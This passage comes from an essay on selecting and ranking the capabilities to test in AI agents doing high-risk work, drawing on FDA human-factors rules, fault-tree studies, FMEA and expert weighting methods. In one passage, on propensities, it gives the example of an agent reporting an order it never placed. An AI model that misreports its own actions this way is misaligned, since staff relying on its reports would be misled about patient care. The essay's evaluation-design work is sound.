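| Find the transformer on the network diagram | The agent picks the one next to it | Matching a name to the right equipment |
| Check that other lines can carry the load | It underestimates demand and causes a blackout | Calculating power flows |
| Open the switches on both sides | It opens one side, and power still arrives from the other | Tracing every source of power |
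| Confirm that the transformer is dead | It assumes its command worked | Checking results against meter readings |
| Tell the crew to start | It names the wrong transformer | Communicating precisely |
| Switch the power back on | It misreads a progress report as "finished" | Understanding the crew's messages |

A team using STPA would start from the agent's commands:

| Command | When there would be danger | Capability to test |
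|---|---|---|
| Switch off | Another controller has just taken the backup line out of service | Keeping up with what other controllers do |
| Start work | The switches are still moving | Waiting for confirmation |
| Switch on | A second crew has joined the job and is still working | Keeping track of who is working where |
| Stop work | Power is about to return during the repair, and the agent says nothing | Watching for danger after its own steps are done |

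Only "waiting for confirmation" clearly overlaps with the first list. The most interesting addition is "stop work". The normal procedure has no such step, so the first team had nowhere to record that the agent might fail to do it. But the STPA table leaves out the arithmetic and diagram reading, where mistakes could kill someone just as easily.

The contrast would be smaller if each team were more thorough. In a later stage of STPA, analysts work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, which could lead them back to a misread diagram. A good engineer on the first team might also think of the second crew. Still, listing failures step by step seems the better starting point for an agent that works alone on a fixed procedure, and STPA is worth the extra effort when several people or systems control the same equipment.

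Both methods depend on what the team can think of. The FDA warns that people's errors with devices often surprise analysts, so it wants manufacturers to watch people use the device in realistic simulations and add any new problems to the list. This should be easier with agents, because a tester can run one through a simulated control room hundreds of times. But those runs won't show how the agent responds to a second crew if nobody thought to put one in the simulation.

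### Which failures count

The lists can soon become too long to test. The FDA's rule for shortening them is to focus on critical tasks, which are those that would or could cause serious harm to the patient or user if done wrongly or not done at all. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), a presentation by two FDA staff, calls this a fundamental consideration in the agency's reviews. The FDA revised its main guidance in August 2026 but kept its focus on critical tasks, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

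The rule is about people using medical devices, but it works for agents if "task" means something the agent does and "harm" includes harm to anyone. The rule deliberately leaves out probability. The FDA's 2016 guidance explains that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and that many such errors go unanticipated until someone sees them in a simulation. Leaving it out makes sense for agents too, because a team that has never seen an agent mix up two transformers might wrongly dismiss the mistake as too unlikely to matter.

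The word "serious" greatly affects which tasks count. A 2016 draft from the FDA's drug centre, for products that combine a drug with a device, counted tasks that could cause any harm (Emergo by UL, 2021). Under that version, a delay that left a patient uncomfortable for an hour could put a task on the list. Limiting the rule to serious harm still doesn't shorten the transformer lists, because every row could end in a death or a dangerous blackout. In very dangerous jobs, the rule is more useful for removing items such as the layout of notes than for choosing among the rest.

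The FDA has also had to separate what is critical from what needs new tests. Its 2022 draft guidance asked for test data whenever a new device had critical tasks. A trade association objected that this ignored other factors relevant to risk, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The final version, from May 2026, adds a decision in which manufacturers also consider how people have used similar devices, how complex the controls are, and whether existing safeguards are adequate, as Lenz (2026) describes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*.

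In Fiala and Maiorana's first example, a new single-use blade for pricking fingers has critical tasks but needs no new test data, because it is simple and similar products have been on sale for years. Their second example, an infusion pump whose programming unit is changing to a colour touchscreen, does need new data. The blade illustrates something close to the earlier distinction between a critical capability and a useful forecasting variable, because testing it again would probably tell the FDA little new. Few agents could qualify for the same exemption, since developers replace the underlying models long before anyone has years of experience with them.

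### Turning failures into capabilities

One failure can have several causes, so a list of failures doesn't show which capabilities an agent lacks. An agent might order ten times too much potassium because it misread a decimal point, converted the units wrongly, or forgot that the patient was already on a drip. The experts also need an agreed vocabulary for capabilities, because one might call the problem "arithmetic" and another "attention to detail", and a tester wouldn't know which benchmark to use.

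In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) studied which occupations AI research was most likely to affect. Lists of work tasks and AI benchmarks have little in common, so the researchers connected 59 tasks to 328 benchmarks through 14 cognitive abilities, such as planning, navigation, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

Six annotators, from a group covering economics, psychology, computer science and the study of occupations, marked an ability for a task only if the task couldn't be done without it. They discussed the results and then repeated the exercise, and an ability counted if at least two of them marked it in the second round. For calculating prices, costs or budgets, all six chose quantitative and logical reasoning, while memory and metacognition (judging one's own abilities and limits) got one vote each and were excluded. For negotiating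 and resolving conflicts, seven abilities counted, including quantitative reasoning with the minimum two votes. A separate group of AI researchers marked which abilities each benchmark required.

The annotators became stricter in the second round, assigning an average of 5.3 abilities per task instead of 6.0, and measured consensus rose from 81% to 88%. These percentages slightly overstate agreement on which abilities a task needs, because they also count agreement on abilities it doesn't need, including easy cases such as navigation for writing an email.

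For high-risk tasks, the main problem is that each ability is marked only as needed or not needed. Splitting a restaurant bill and calculating a child's dose both need quantitative reasoning, but an agent that can do the first may fail at the second.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, added levels of difficulty to this vocabulary. Their system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover broad abilities and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A language model used written descriptions of each level to rate 16,108 benchmark questions on all 18 scales.

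A tester can rate tasks and AI systems on the same scales. Suppose a dosing problem needs level 4 quantitative reasoning and level 1 social understanding. An agent with level 2 quantitative reasoning will probably fail, however good its social understanding is, and the tester can see why. Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 language models and found that demand levels predicted success on individual questions better than methods that didn't use them, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

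The scale for the amount of work is useful for assessing agents that do long tasks. An agent that gets each simple sum right 99% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 90% of the time, if its errors are independent. Ten sums require no more mathematical ability than one, so a tester would be wrong to attribute the lower success rate to weaker arithmetic.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, also from 2025, help policymakers follow the progress of AI as a whole. They compare AI with human ability on nine scales of five levels each, and include physical abilities such as manipulating objects, which ADeLe's text questions can't test. ADeLe is more useful for choosing and testing capabilities in a particular task. A hospital could borrow the names of the OECD's abilities, but it couldn't tell from a rating for AI in general whether its own agent could calculate a dose.

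No list of abilities covers everything an agent might do wrong. An agent that reports an order it never placed may be able to check whether the order went through but tend not to. A tendency to behave in a certain way is called a propensity, and researchers have begun to measure propensities separately from abilities, as in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). A tester can account for this by writing "checks, without being told to, that the order went through" on the list instead of "can check".

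### How fine the list should be

Prunty and colleagues' 2026 adaptation of the ADeLe method shows what can go wrong with a short, general list of capabilities. They started with 18 capabilities and asked two language models to rate how much of each one about 20,000 benchmark questions required. The models hardly agreed on two of the capabilities, so the researchers dropped both. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions that required a lot of one capability often required a lot of others, which made the capabilities hard to tell apart.

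One of the two capabilities they dropped was prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later. Dropping it is reasonable for a general survey of office work, but would be a mistake for the agents in this section. The hospital agent may have to check a patient's potassium again in six hours, and the control-room agent has to remember throughout the repair that people are touching the transformer. A capability can be critical even if existing benchmarks can't measure it, in which case someone needs to write a new test.

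The researchers also asked workers which capabilities their jobs needed. Each of the 410 people whose answers they kept chose the five most important activities in their work, picked five capabilities for each activity, and divided 100 points among those capabilities. Planning, language and three kinds of memory ranked near the top for almost every activity. When the researchers combined these weights with the profiles of six AI systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities. At this level of detail, the list helped to compare AI systems but did little to distinguish one job from another.

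Prunty and colleagues note that their workers rated importance, which isn't the same as difficulty. They also note that people and AI systems may do the same job in different ways, and that tools can make up for a model's weaknesses. A hospital that gives its agent a reliable dose calculator should worry less about arithmetic and more about whether the agent enters the right numbers. The list should therefore describe what the whole agent, including its tools, has to get right, and not just the model's abilities.

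A very long list of capabilities can be hard to test. If each capability needed its own 300 error-free runs to support the 1% bound described earlier, eight capabilities would take 2,400 runs and sixty would take 18,000. The actual number of runs could be much lower, since a single medication order uses many capabilities at once, but then the tester has to work out which one caused each failure.

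Merging capabilities saves work but can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose an agent gets every conversion from micrograms to milligrams wrong and every other calculation right. If those conversions make up 1% of its calculations, it will score 99% for "arithmetic", but any patient whose dose depends on one will get the wrong amount.

Tolan and colleagues sensibly kept two of their 14 abilities separate if a person or machine could conceivably be good at one and bad at the other. Agents' abilities are so uneven that this rule, applied strictly, would separate almost all of them. For high-risk tasks, it makes sense to also require that confusing two abilities could lead to serious harm. Unit conversion then gets its own line on the hospital's list, while spelling and grammar can share one.

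## What experts leave off the list

Splitting capabilities too finely wastes some testing, but leaving one out is worse, because nobody scores it, tests it or puts it in the forecast. Experts often leave things out, even on subjects they know well, and they can think a list is complete when it has large gaps.

### The car that won't start

In the classic experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (*Fault Trees*, 1978) showed students a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

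Other students saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. If they had noticed the gaps, they would have moved the missing branches' share of failures into "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test with garage mechanics. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Cause | Students, full tree | Students, short tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, short tree |
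|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Starting system | 20% | missing | 11% | missing |
| Ignition system | 14% | missing | 25% | missing |
| Mischief | 5% | missing | 3% | missing |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 6% | 22% |

For the students, "all other problems" should have risen from 8% to 47%, but it only reached 14%. Most of the missing share went to the battery and the fuel system. A third group of students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and put "all other problems" at 23% when it should have been 61%. The 47% and 61% are based on the answers of the students who saw the full tree, since nobody counted real breakdowns.

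The instructions had told everyone that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility. In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought that starting failures were less likely overall. This is a bad sign for forecasts because it suggests that an incomplete list of an agent's weaknesses could make the agent seem safer overall.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, but their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. The mechanics moved 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while students who saw the same short tree moved 16%. The comparison is rough because there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were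 less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully. A pharmacist checking a list of an agent's capabilities would probably notice more gaps than a layperson, but not all of them.

### Why the gaps are hard to see

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the bias: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and causes come to mind less easily when the tree omits them. Ambiguity means that the boundaries between branches are unclear, so someone who thinks of a worn starter motor might count it under "battery". Credibility means that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

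Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the cause is availability, a panel needs prompts that bring more capabilities to mind. If it is ambiguity, the panel needs clearer definitions. If it is credibility, the panel needs to have experts write their own lists before they see anyone else's. The warning in the original instructions is some evidence against the credibility explanation, although one sentence of warning may do little to counter the influence of a professional-looking diagram.

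The way a list divides things up also affects how important they seem. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a branch mattered more when they saw it divided into two. One possible reason is that people start from an even split across the items on the list and adjust too little. Suppose an expert believes that dose calculation accounts for 30% of the harm an agent might do, but gives answers halfway between that belief and an even split. On a list of four capabilities, dose calculation gets 27.5%. If someone divides it into "unit conversion" and "other arithmetic", the list has five items and those two get 35% between them, which makes the other capabilities look less important.

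There are still good reasons to give unit conversion its own line. A sensible precaution is to ask experts to divide the harm among a few broad groups of capabilities first, then within each group.

### Steps that experts no longer notice

Experts also leave out things they do without thinking. After years of practice, a surgeon no longer consciously decides how to angle an instrument, and so may not mention it when explaining the operation. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, note that experts in many fields often omit critical information about their judgements and decisions.

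Researchers can measure what experts leave out by filming surgeons as they teach, then interviewing them in detail about the same procedure. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes this method with three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the neck. In similar work on colonoscopy, one of three expert surgeons described only half of the "how-to" steps while teaching.

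Surgeons also differ in what they leave out. When three surgeons described a basic skill, such as stitching a wound or splinting a hand, each omitted 27% to 40% of the steps on average, depending on the skill. Only 30% to 48% of the steps appeared in all three accounts.

Experts may not list the steps they do automatically, which is a problem for anyone choosing what to test in an agent, because the agent may be unable to do those steps. The pharmacist who stopped a potassium order because the result looked odd might never list "noticing odd results" as a capability, since it may seem like just part of reading a chart. Asking the pharmacist to try harder may not help much, because the skill is hard to put into words. It is probably better to watch the pharmacist work, or to have a beginner follow the pharmacist's instructions exactly and see where the beginner gets stuck.

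### Forgetting what matters

People even forget their own priorities. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school or a summer internship. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which of those they had already written down.

In all three studies, the students had failed to name more than half of the objectives they ticked. Those choosing an internship had a week to think, a reminder, and encouragement to consult other people, but they still named an average of 6.8 relevant objectives and missed 7.9. They rated the missed objectives almost as highly as the ones they had named (6.8 out of 9, compared with 7.4). In one of the business school studies, 35% of the students had left out their most important objective.

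People may have ticked some items just because they sounded reasonable. But the internship students gave an average of only 2.9 to an objective that the researchers had added as a check, so they weren't just rating everything highly. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that the studies don't show that the omissions led to worse decisions.

A business case gives a better idea of how a panel might do. Keeney interviewed 12 executives separately about what a new software company, part of the disc-drive maker Seagate, should try to achieve. Together they named 39 specific objectives, and when they saw the combined list they agreed that it described what the company wanted. On average, each executive had named 36% of the objectives. No objective was named by all 12, and three were named by only one person each.

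The published record of who named what can be used to calculate how much of the list smaller panels would have named. Three executives picked at random would have named 72% on average, and six would have named 90%. These figures overstate how complete a smaller panel's list would be, because the full list contains only what the 12 executives thought of, but they suggest that the first few extra people add a great deal.

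### Two hospital teams

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, provide evidence much closer to the hospital agent. They asked two teams at two hospitals in the same English health trust to list what could go wrong with two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team included people from several professions, and both followed the same standard method.

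The teams agreed on the main steps of the process, and a researcher who watched staff at work found the same steps. But the teams disagreed about what could go wrong. Each listed 50 failures, and only 17 were on both lists.

Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Applied to the two teams, the estimate is

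**total failures ≈ 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147**

The teams found 83 different failures between them, so about 64 would still be missing. This estimate assumes that the teams' lists were independent and that every failure was equally easy to think of. The true total is higher if some failures are more obvious to everyone, and lower if the teams described some of the same failures in different words. The exact figure is unreliable, but the 83 failures are probably not close to a complete list.

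Shebl and colleagues also compared the lists with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed. Two were prescriptions for the wrong route, and seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. A senior doctor who read the lists noticed that they also left out checking for allergies.

Perhaps the experts left omitted doses off the list because there is no action to examine for mistakes when a nurse doesn't give a drug. A team using STPA would have asked early on what happens when someone fails to give a command, and that question should have led the team to omitted doses.

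### Getting more onto the list

The cheapest remedy is to tell experts that they have probably missed a lot and ask for more. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, tested this on 295 business students, who had first listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship. The researchers then gave them one of six requests:

| Second request | Objectives added, on average |
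|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| Warning that people usually miss over half, then "add any" | 2.77 |
| Same warning, with four categories to think about | 3.56 |
| Same warning, "add at least three" | 3.08 |
| Same warning, "add at least six" | 3.90 |
| Same warning, "add at least nine" | 4.87 |

The students rated the added objectives as highly as the original ones, so they weren't just padding their lists. Bond and colleagues suggest asking people to roughly double their first list. Experts naming capabilities might pad more than students naming their own goals, but an unnecessary item would only add some testing.

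The evidence for prompting by category is weaker. The categories in the table added slightly more than the warning alone, but the difference could be due to chance. In another experiment, students who saw categories from the start wrote longer lists than those who didn't, but later recognised just as many objectives they had missed. The extra items made their lists more detailed without making them more complete. Categories seem most useful on a second pass, after experts have run out of their own ideas.

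Showing experts a few examples first may lead them to leave more off their lists. Students who were given four sample objectives later recognised an average of 10.8 that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who were given none. All four examples were about the quality or reputation of the school, so a more varied set might have led to fewer omissions. Still, the result supports having experts write their own lists before they see a colleague's or a language model's.

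Bond and colleagues recommend that people make their own lists before any group discussion for a similar reason: hearing other people's ideas draws attention away from one's own. They didn't test this on groups. The better evidence for combining separate lists is how little they overlap, as with the Seagate executives and the hospital teams. Adding the second hospital team's list increased the number of failures identified from 50 to 83. It didn't help with omitted doses, because two teams with similar training and experience can overlook the same things.

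Incident records would have shown that one. Shebl and colleagues suggest giving such records to the teams, though they didn't test whether this would improve the lists. The records also have large gaps. In one comparison they cite, hospital reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reviewing patients' notes. In another, voluntary reports captured 1% of prescribing errors. It therefore makes sense to add a capability to the list when an incident is reported, but not to remove one just because there are no reports.

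The remaining remedy is to add an explicit "other" item to the list. The car experiment had one, but people gave it far too small a share. It may work better as a blank that experts must fill with specific suggestions, as in the experiment with the students' second requests.

A forecaster still needs to allow for what the list omits, and could base that allowance on how much earlier lists missed. In the hospital study, 41% of the reported incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed. Because there were only 22 incidents, the long-run figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 61%, and the figure for AI agents may be quite different. Even 23% is well above the 14% that students gave to "all other problems" when half the tree was missing.

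### New abilities and old accidents

Incident records and experts' memories are both limited to past events. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". These residents treated the worst flood they had recently seen as the worst they needed to worry about.

Experts listing an agent's capabilities may do the same. A pharmacist will think first of mistakes that nurses and doctors make, which usually affect one patient at a time. An agent that handles every order in a hospital could misinterpret a new dosing rule and apply it to hundreds of patients in a morning. No incident report describes this because no member of staff could do it. The capability to test might be "stopping when many orders change at once", which is unlikely to appear on a list based on human errors.

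Shebl and colleagues warn that lists of failures go out of date as hospitals introduce new technology, such as electronic prescribing. A hospital should therefore ask for a new list whenever its agent gains a new tool or permission. The list should start with anything the agent can now do that nobody in the job could do before.

Slovic and colleagues' examples of how experts overlook dangers could also serve as prompts. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the cables for supposedly separate safety systems ran close together. A hospital might ask whether its agent and the AI system that checks it are built on the same model and so might misread the same chart. Slovic and colleagues also point out that dams and levees make people feel safe enough to build on flood plains, so floods become rarer but do more damage. Nurses might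 likewise check doses less carefully once an agent has gone months without a mistake.

This kind of brainstorming can go too far. Slovic and colleagues point out that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. They note that biologists who raised the remote risks of genetic engineering in the 1970s soon regretted it. Listing an exotic failure may make it look more dangerous than it is, but it also lets someone test for it.

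## Scoring and ranking the capabilities

Once a panel has finished its list, a hospital might have sixty capabilities and only enough time to test ten thoroughly, so someone has to rank them. The ranking method matters because experts who know which mistakes kill people can still end up ranking a harmless one first.

### Rating importance

The simplest method is to have each expert rate every capability's importance from 1 to 10, then average the ratings. This is quick, but an average only makes sense if the experts use the scale in the same way. Two pharmacists who consider a capability equally important may rate it 7 and 9, and an expert who gives every capability an 8 doesn't help rank them.

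Industrial psychologists know a good deal about such ratings from job analysis, in which workers or supervisors rate the parts of a job before an employer decides what to test in applicants. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. Reliability between raters, where 1 would be perfect consistency, averaged 0.77 for specific tasks, such as recommending a medication schedule to a patient, and 0.61 for broad activities, such as supervising other people's work.

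That looks like a good reason to keep the list specific, but the studies had different numbers of raters, and averaging more people's ratings makes the result more reliable. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

**k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]**

If *r* is only 0.1, five raters give a reliability of 0.36 and 25 give 0.74. Dierdorff and Wilson used this formula to adjust for the numbers of raters and items. With 25 raters and 300 items, ratings of specific tasks were still more reliable than ratings of broad activities (0.73 against 0.65). With five raters and 100 items, ratings of broad activities were slightly more reliable (0.38 against 0.31). Most panels on AI agents will be closer to five people than to 25, and at that size a second panel could easily produce a different order, whichever kind of item it rated. A better reason for being specific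 is that a tester knows how to test an item like "converts micrograms to milligrams".

Trained analysts also gave more reliable ratings than people who did the job, with adjusted reliabilities of 0.76 and 0.39 for five raters and 100 specific tasks. Ratings of importance (0.43) were more reliable than ratings of frequency (0.29). Most of these figures rest on only about ten estimates each, but they support using tests rather than raters to measure frequency where possible.

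Dierdorff and Wilson left out ratings of the abilities and other qualities that workers need, which are closer to what a panel rates for an agent. In *Effects of Descriptor Specificity and Observability*, Dierdorff and Morgeson looked at importance ratings from 47,137 people in more than 300 occupations. Ratings were less reliable when the items were vague and hard to observe, as personality traits are. Ratings of "good clinical judgement" would probably be less reliable for the same reason.

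Even the words "ability to" can change the answers. *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis* (Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues, 2004) analysed surveys from 431 clerical workers at a US public organisation. Some workers saw a list of tasks, such as recording phone messages, and others saw the same list with "ability to" in front of each item. In 11 of 12 areas of the job, the second group said that more of the items were part of their work. The researchers had also made up 14 items, such as checking documents against standards that the organisation didn't have. The second group ticked an average of 2.04 of these, compared with 1.00 in the first group.

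The average importance ratings didn't rise, because people considered most of the extra items they ticked minor. An analyst who looked only at averages would have missed the inflation.

Morgeson and colleagues think the workers wanted to make themselves look good. The 48 supervisors and job analysts who rated the same jobs didn't consistently inflate their ratings, which supports this explanation, though the researchers didn't give them the made-up items. A pharmacist rating an agent has less reason to boast, but one who expects the agent to replace them might exaggerate how much the job demands. It would take little effort to write each item as something the agent does, and to include a few capabilities the job plainly doesn't need to see who ticks them.

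### The risk priority number

A single importance rating combines how bad a failure is, how often it happens and whether anyone would notice. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) rates these separately. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a 10 for detection means the failure is very hard to detect. It then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. The method dates from 1949 and came to the car industry through Ford in the 1970s, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022). Shebl and colleagues describe a health care version that uses the same calculation.

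Here is how it might rank two of the hospital agent's capabilities, using invented figures. The lower half of the table applies the earlier expected-loss formula to a single use.

| | Reading the allergy record | Summarising notes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity rating | 9 | 4 |
| Occurrence rating | 3 | 7 |
| Detection rating | 6 | 6 |
| **Risk priority number** | **162** | **168** |
| Chance of failure | 0.001 | 0.05 |
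| Chance that nobody catches it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average harm if nobody does | $1,000,000 | $500 |
| **Expected loss per use** | **$500** | **$12.50** |

The risk priority number puts clumsy summaries ahead of missed allergies, although missed allergies have 40 times the expected loss.

This happens because the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they show only which of two things is greater. In this example, a severity of 9 is 2,000 times as bad as a severity of 4, but the ratio of the ratings is only 2.25. The failure rates differ by a factor of 50, and the ratio of their ratings, 7 and 3, is 2.33. Multiplying the ratings therefore gives the 50-fold difference slightly more influence than the 2,000-fold one. Quality Digest calls this multiplication invalid because it assumes distances between ratings that ordinal numbers don't have.

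Real rating scales compress the numbers in a similar way. On the car industry's occurrence scale, which iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference* reproduces, a 7 means one failure in 20 and a 3 means one in 15,000. Going from 9 to 10 multiplies the failure rate by 1.5, but going from 2 to 3 multiplies it by ten. The hospital in the example must be using a different scale, because on this one a failure rate of one in 1,000 falls between 4 and 5. Either rating would put the allergy record first, with a score of 216 or 270, so the ranking depends on how the scale assigns numbers to failure rates.

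The order also depends on small differences in opinion. A one-point change in the right direction to any of the six ratings would reverse it, and a panel of five is unlikely to be that precise.

Adding the ratings would make more sense if the scales were logarithmic, with each step multiplying the real quantity by the same amount. The sums are 18 for the allergy record and 17 for the notes, which ranks them correctly. But in this example, a one-point increase in severity multiplies the harm by about 4.6 on average, while a one-point increase in occurrence multiplies the failure rate by about 2.7, so adding still gives severity too little weight.

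### What newer standards do

The car industry has been moving away from the risk priority number. SAE International, an engineering standards body, had already played down fixed thresholds in its earlier standard. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains that the joint handbook published by the German and North American industry associations in 2019 replaces the number with a rating called action priority. SAE International's *J1739* (2021) also introduced action priority, though Barsalou notes that companies following it may use either method.

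To find the action priority, a team looks up its three ratings in a table, which gives a priority of high, medium or low. Severity counts most and detection least. Barsalou gives the example of two failures that both have a risk priority number of 120. One threatens someone's life (10 × 6 × 2) and has a high action priority. Customers would hardly notice the other (2 × 6 × 10), and its action priority is low.

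Barsalou also generated 10,000 random sets of ratings to compare the methods, treating a risk priority number of 100 as the threshold for action. Of the 3,199 sets with a high action priority, 249 were below the threshold, so a team relying on that threshold would have ignored them. Another 625 sets had a low action priority but were at or above the threshold. Real failures aren't random, so these proportions may be quite different in practice.

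Action priority only partly solves the problem for the hospital agent. Barsalou's version of the table rates both the allergy record and the notes as medium. If the detection rating for both were 7 instead of 6, the allergy record would move up to high and the notes would stay at medium. Because there are only three levels, a list of sixty capabilities will have many ties.

The best part of the newer approach may be that the team must respond to a high rating by either taking action or writing down why the existing measures are good enough. A hospital could adopt the same rule for testing, so that nobody can quietly drop a high-priority capability because it is awkward to test.

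Other methods also avoid multiplying the ratings. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) ranks failures without converting verbal ratings into numbers. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) combines the ratings into a three-digit code, with severity first, so the allergy record becomes 936 and the notes 476. This puts the two in the right order, but it would also rank a failure rated 911 above one rated 899, which happens far more often and is much harder to catch. The international standard for failure analysis (IEC, 2018) now includes alternative ways to calculate the risk priority number and a method based on a criticality matrix.

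A team that can estimate failure rates and costs directly, even roughly, doesn't need any of these. Rounding the failure rates and costs in the example to the nearest power of ten still gives the allergy record ten times the expected loss of the notes. Ratings from 1 to 10 lose the most important information, even though they feel more modest than a guess of "about a million dollars".

### Asking experts to choose

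Some experts dislike putting a price on a death, and may find it easier to say which of two failures would be worse. In a paired comparison, each expert sees two capabilities at a time and picks the more critical one. An analyst can turn the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Each capability has a score *w*, and the chance that an expert picks capability *i* over capability *j* is

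**wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)**

Suppose 15 pharmacists compare three capabilities. Ten of them pick reading the allergy record over converting units, and ten pick converting units over checking kidney function. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 fit these choices, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) are both two thirds. The formula then predicts that 4/(4 + 1), or 12 of the 15, will pick the allergy record over kidney function. If only five do, a single scale of importance doesn't describe their judgements. Perhaps they imagined different patients in different comparisons.

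Paired comparison is good for ranking capabilities but can't replace an estimate of harm. A score of 4 against 2 means that experts pick the first capability twice as often as the second, not that its failures do twice the harm. If all 15 pharmacists can see that one failure is slightly worse than another, all 15 will pick it, just as they would if it were a thousand times worse. A capability that wins every comparison has no finite score that fits best.

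Comparing every pair also takes a long time. A list of *n* capabilities has n × (n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight capabilities but 1,770 for sixty. The effort can be worthwhile for short lists. Morgeson and colleagues mention an experiment in which Sackett, Cornelius and Carron compared eight jobs in 28 pairs and classified them the same way a full task analysis did.

Best–worst choice needs fewer questions. The expert sees perhaps four capabilities and picks the most and least critical. If the expert picks A as most critical and D as least, those two answers settle five of the six pairs, because A ranks above B, C and D, and B and C rank above D. Sixty sets of four are enough to show each of sixty capabilities four times, and an analyst can divide the sets among several experts. The simplest score for a capability subtracts the number of times experts pick it as least critical from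 the number of times they pick it as most critical, then divides the result by the number of times it appears.

Both methods give only relative results, because some capability always has to rank first. The top ten from a list of sixty trivial capabilities would look just like a top ten of capabilities whose failure could kill someone. An easy remedy is to show experts the finished ranking and ask how far down the list a failure could still cause serious harm.

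### Swing weights and the range of outcomes

The importance of a capability also depends on how much the available agents differ at it. Suppose a hospital is choosing between several agents that all misread between 0.1% and 0.2% of allergy records, but get between 0.1% and 3% of unit conversions wrong. The choice of agent will have more effect on the harm from unit conversion, even though a pharmacist would probably call reading allergy records more important because each failure does more damage.

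Swing weights are meant to capture this. The expert imagines an agent that is as bad as the worst one on every capability and says which single capability they would most like to bring up to the level of the best. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The expert gives points to the other swings in proportion, and the analyst divides each by the total. If an expert judged the invented agents below perfectly, the weights would match the last column:

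| Capability | Average cost of a failure, after checks | Failure rate, best to worst agent | Difference in loss per use | Swing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting units | $100,000 | 0.1% to 3% | $2,900 | 85% |
| Reading the allergy record | $500,000 | 0.1% to 0.2% | $500 | 15% |
| Summarising notes | $250 | 1% to 9% | $20 | under 1% |

People adjust swing weights too little when the range of outcomes changes. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) found that when people simply rated importance, their weights didn't respond to the range. Swing weights did respond, as did weights from trade-off questions, which ask how much of one thing someone would give up for another, but neither responded enough. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) puts Fischer's results on an index from 0 (no adjustment)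 to 1 (full adjustment). Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber) also found too little adjustment, with an average of 0.34 on the same index.

One of Monat's examples shows how weighted scores can mislead. A car buyer gives price 70% of the weight and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the best car on each measure scores 10 and the worst scores 0, the cheapest car wins easily, even though it saves at most $200 and is no better than either of the others on anything else. With weights adjusted as far as Fischer's swing weights were, the cheapest car still beats the most expensive one by 5.07 to 4.94, but with full adjustment the most expensive car wins by 8.21 to 1.79.

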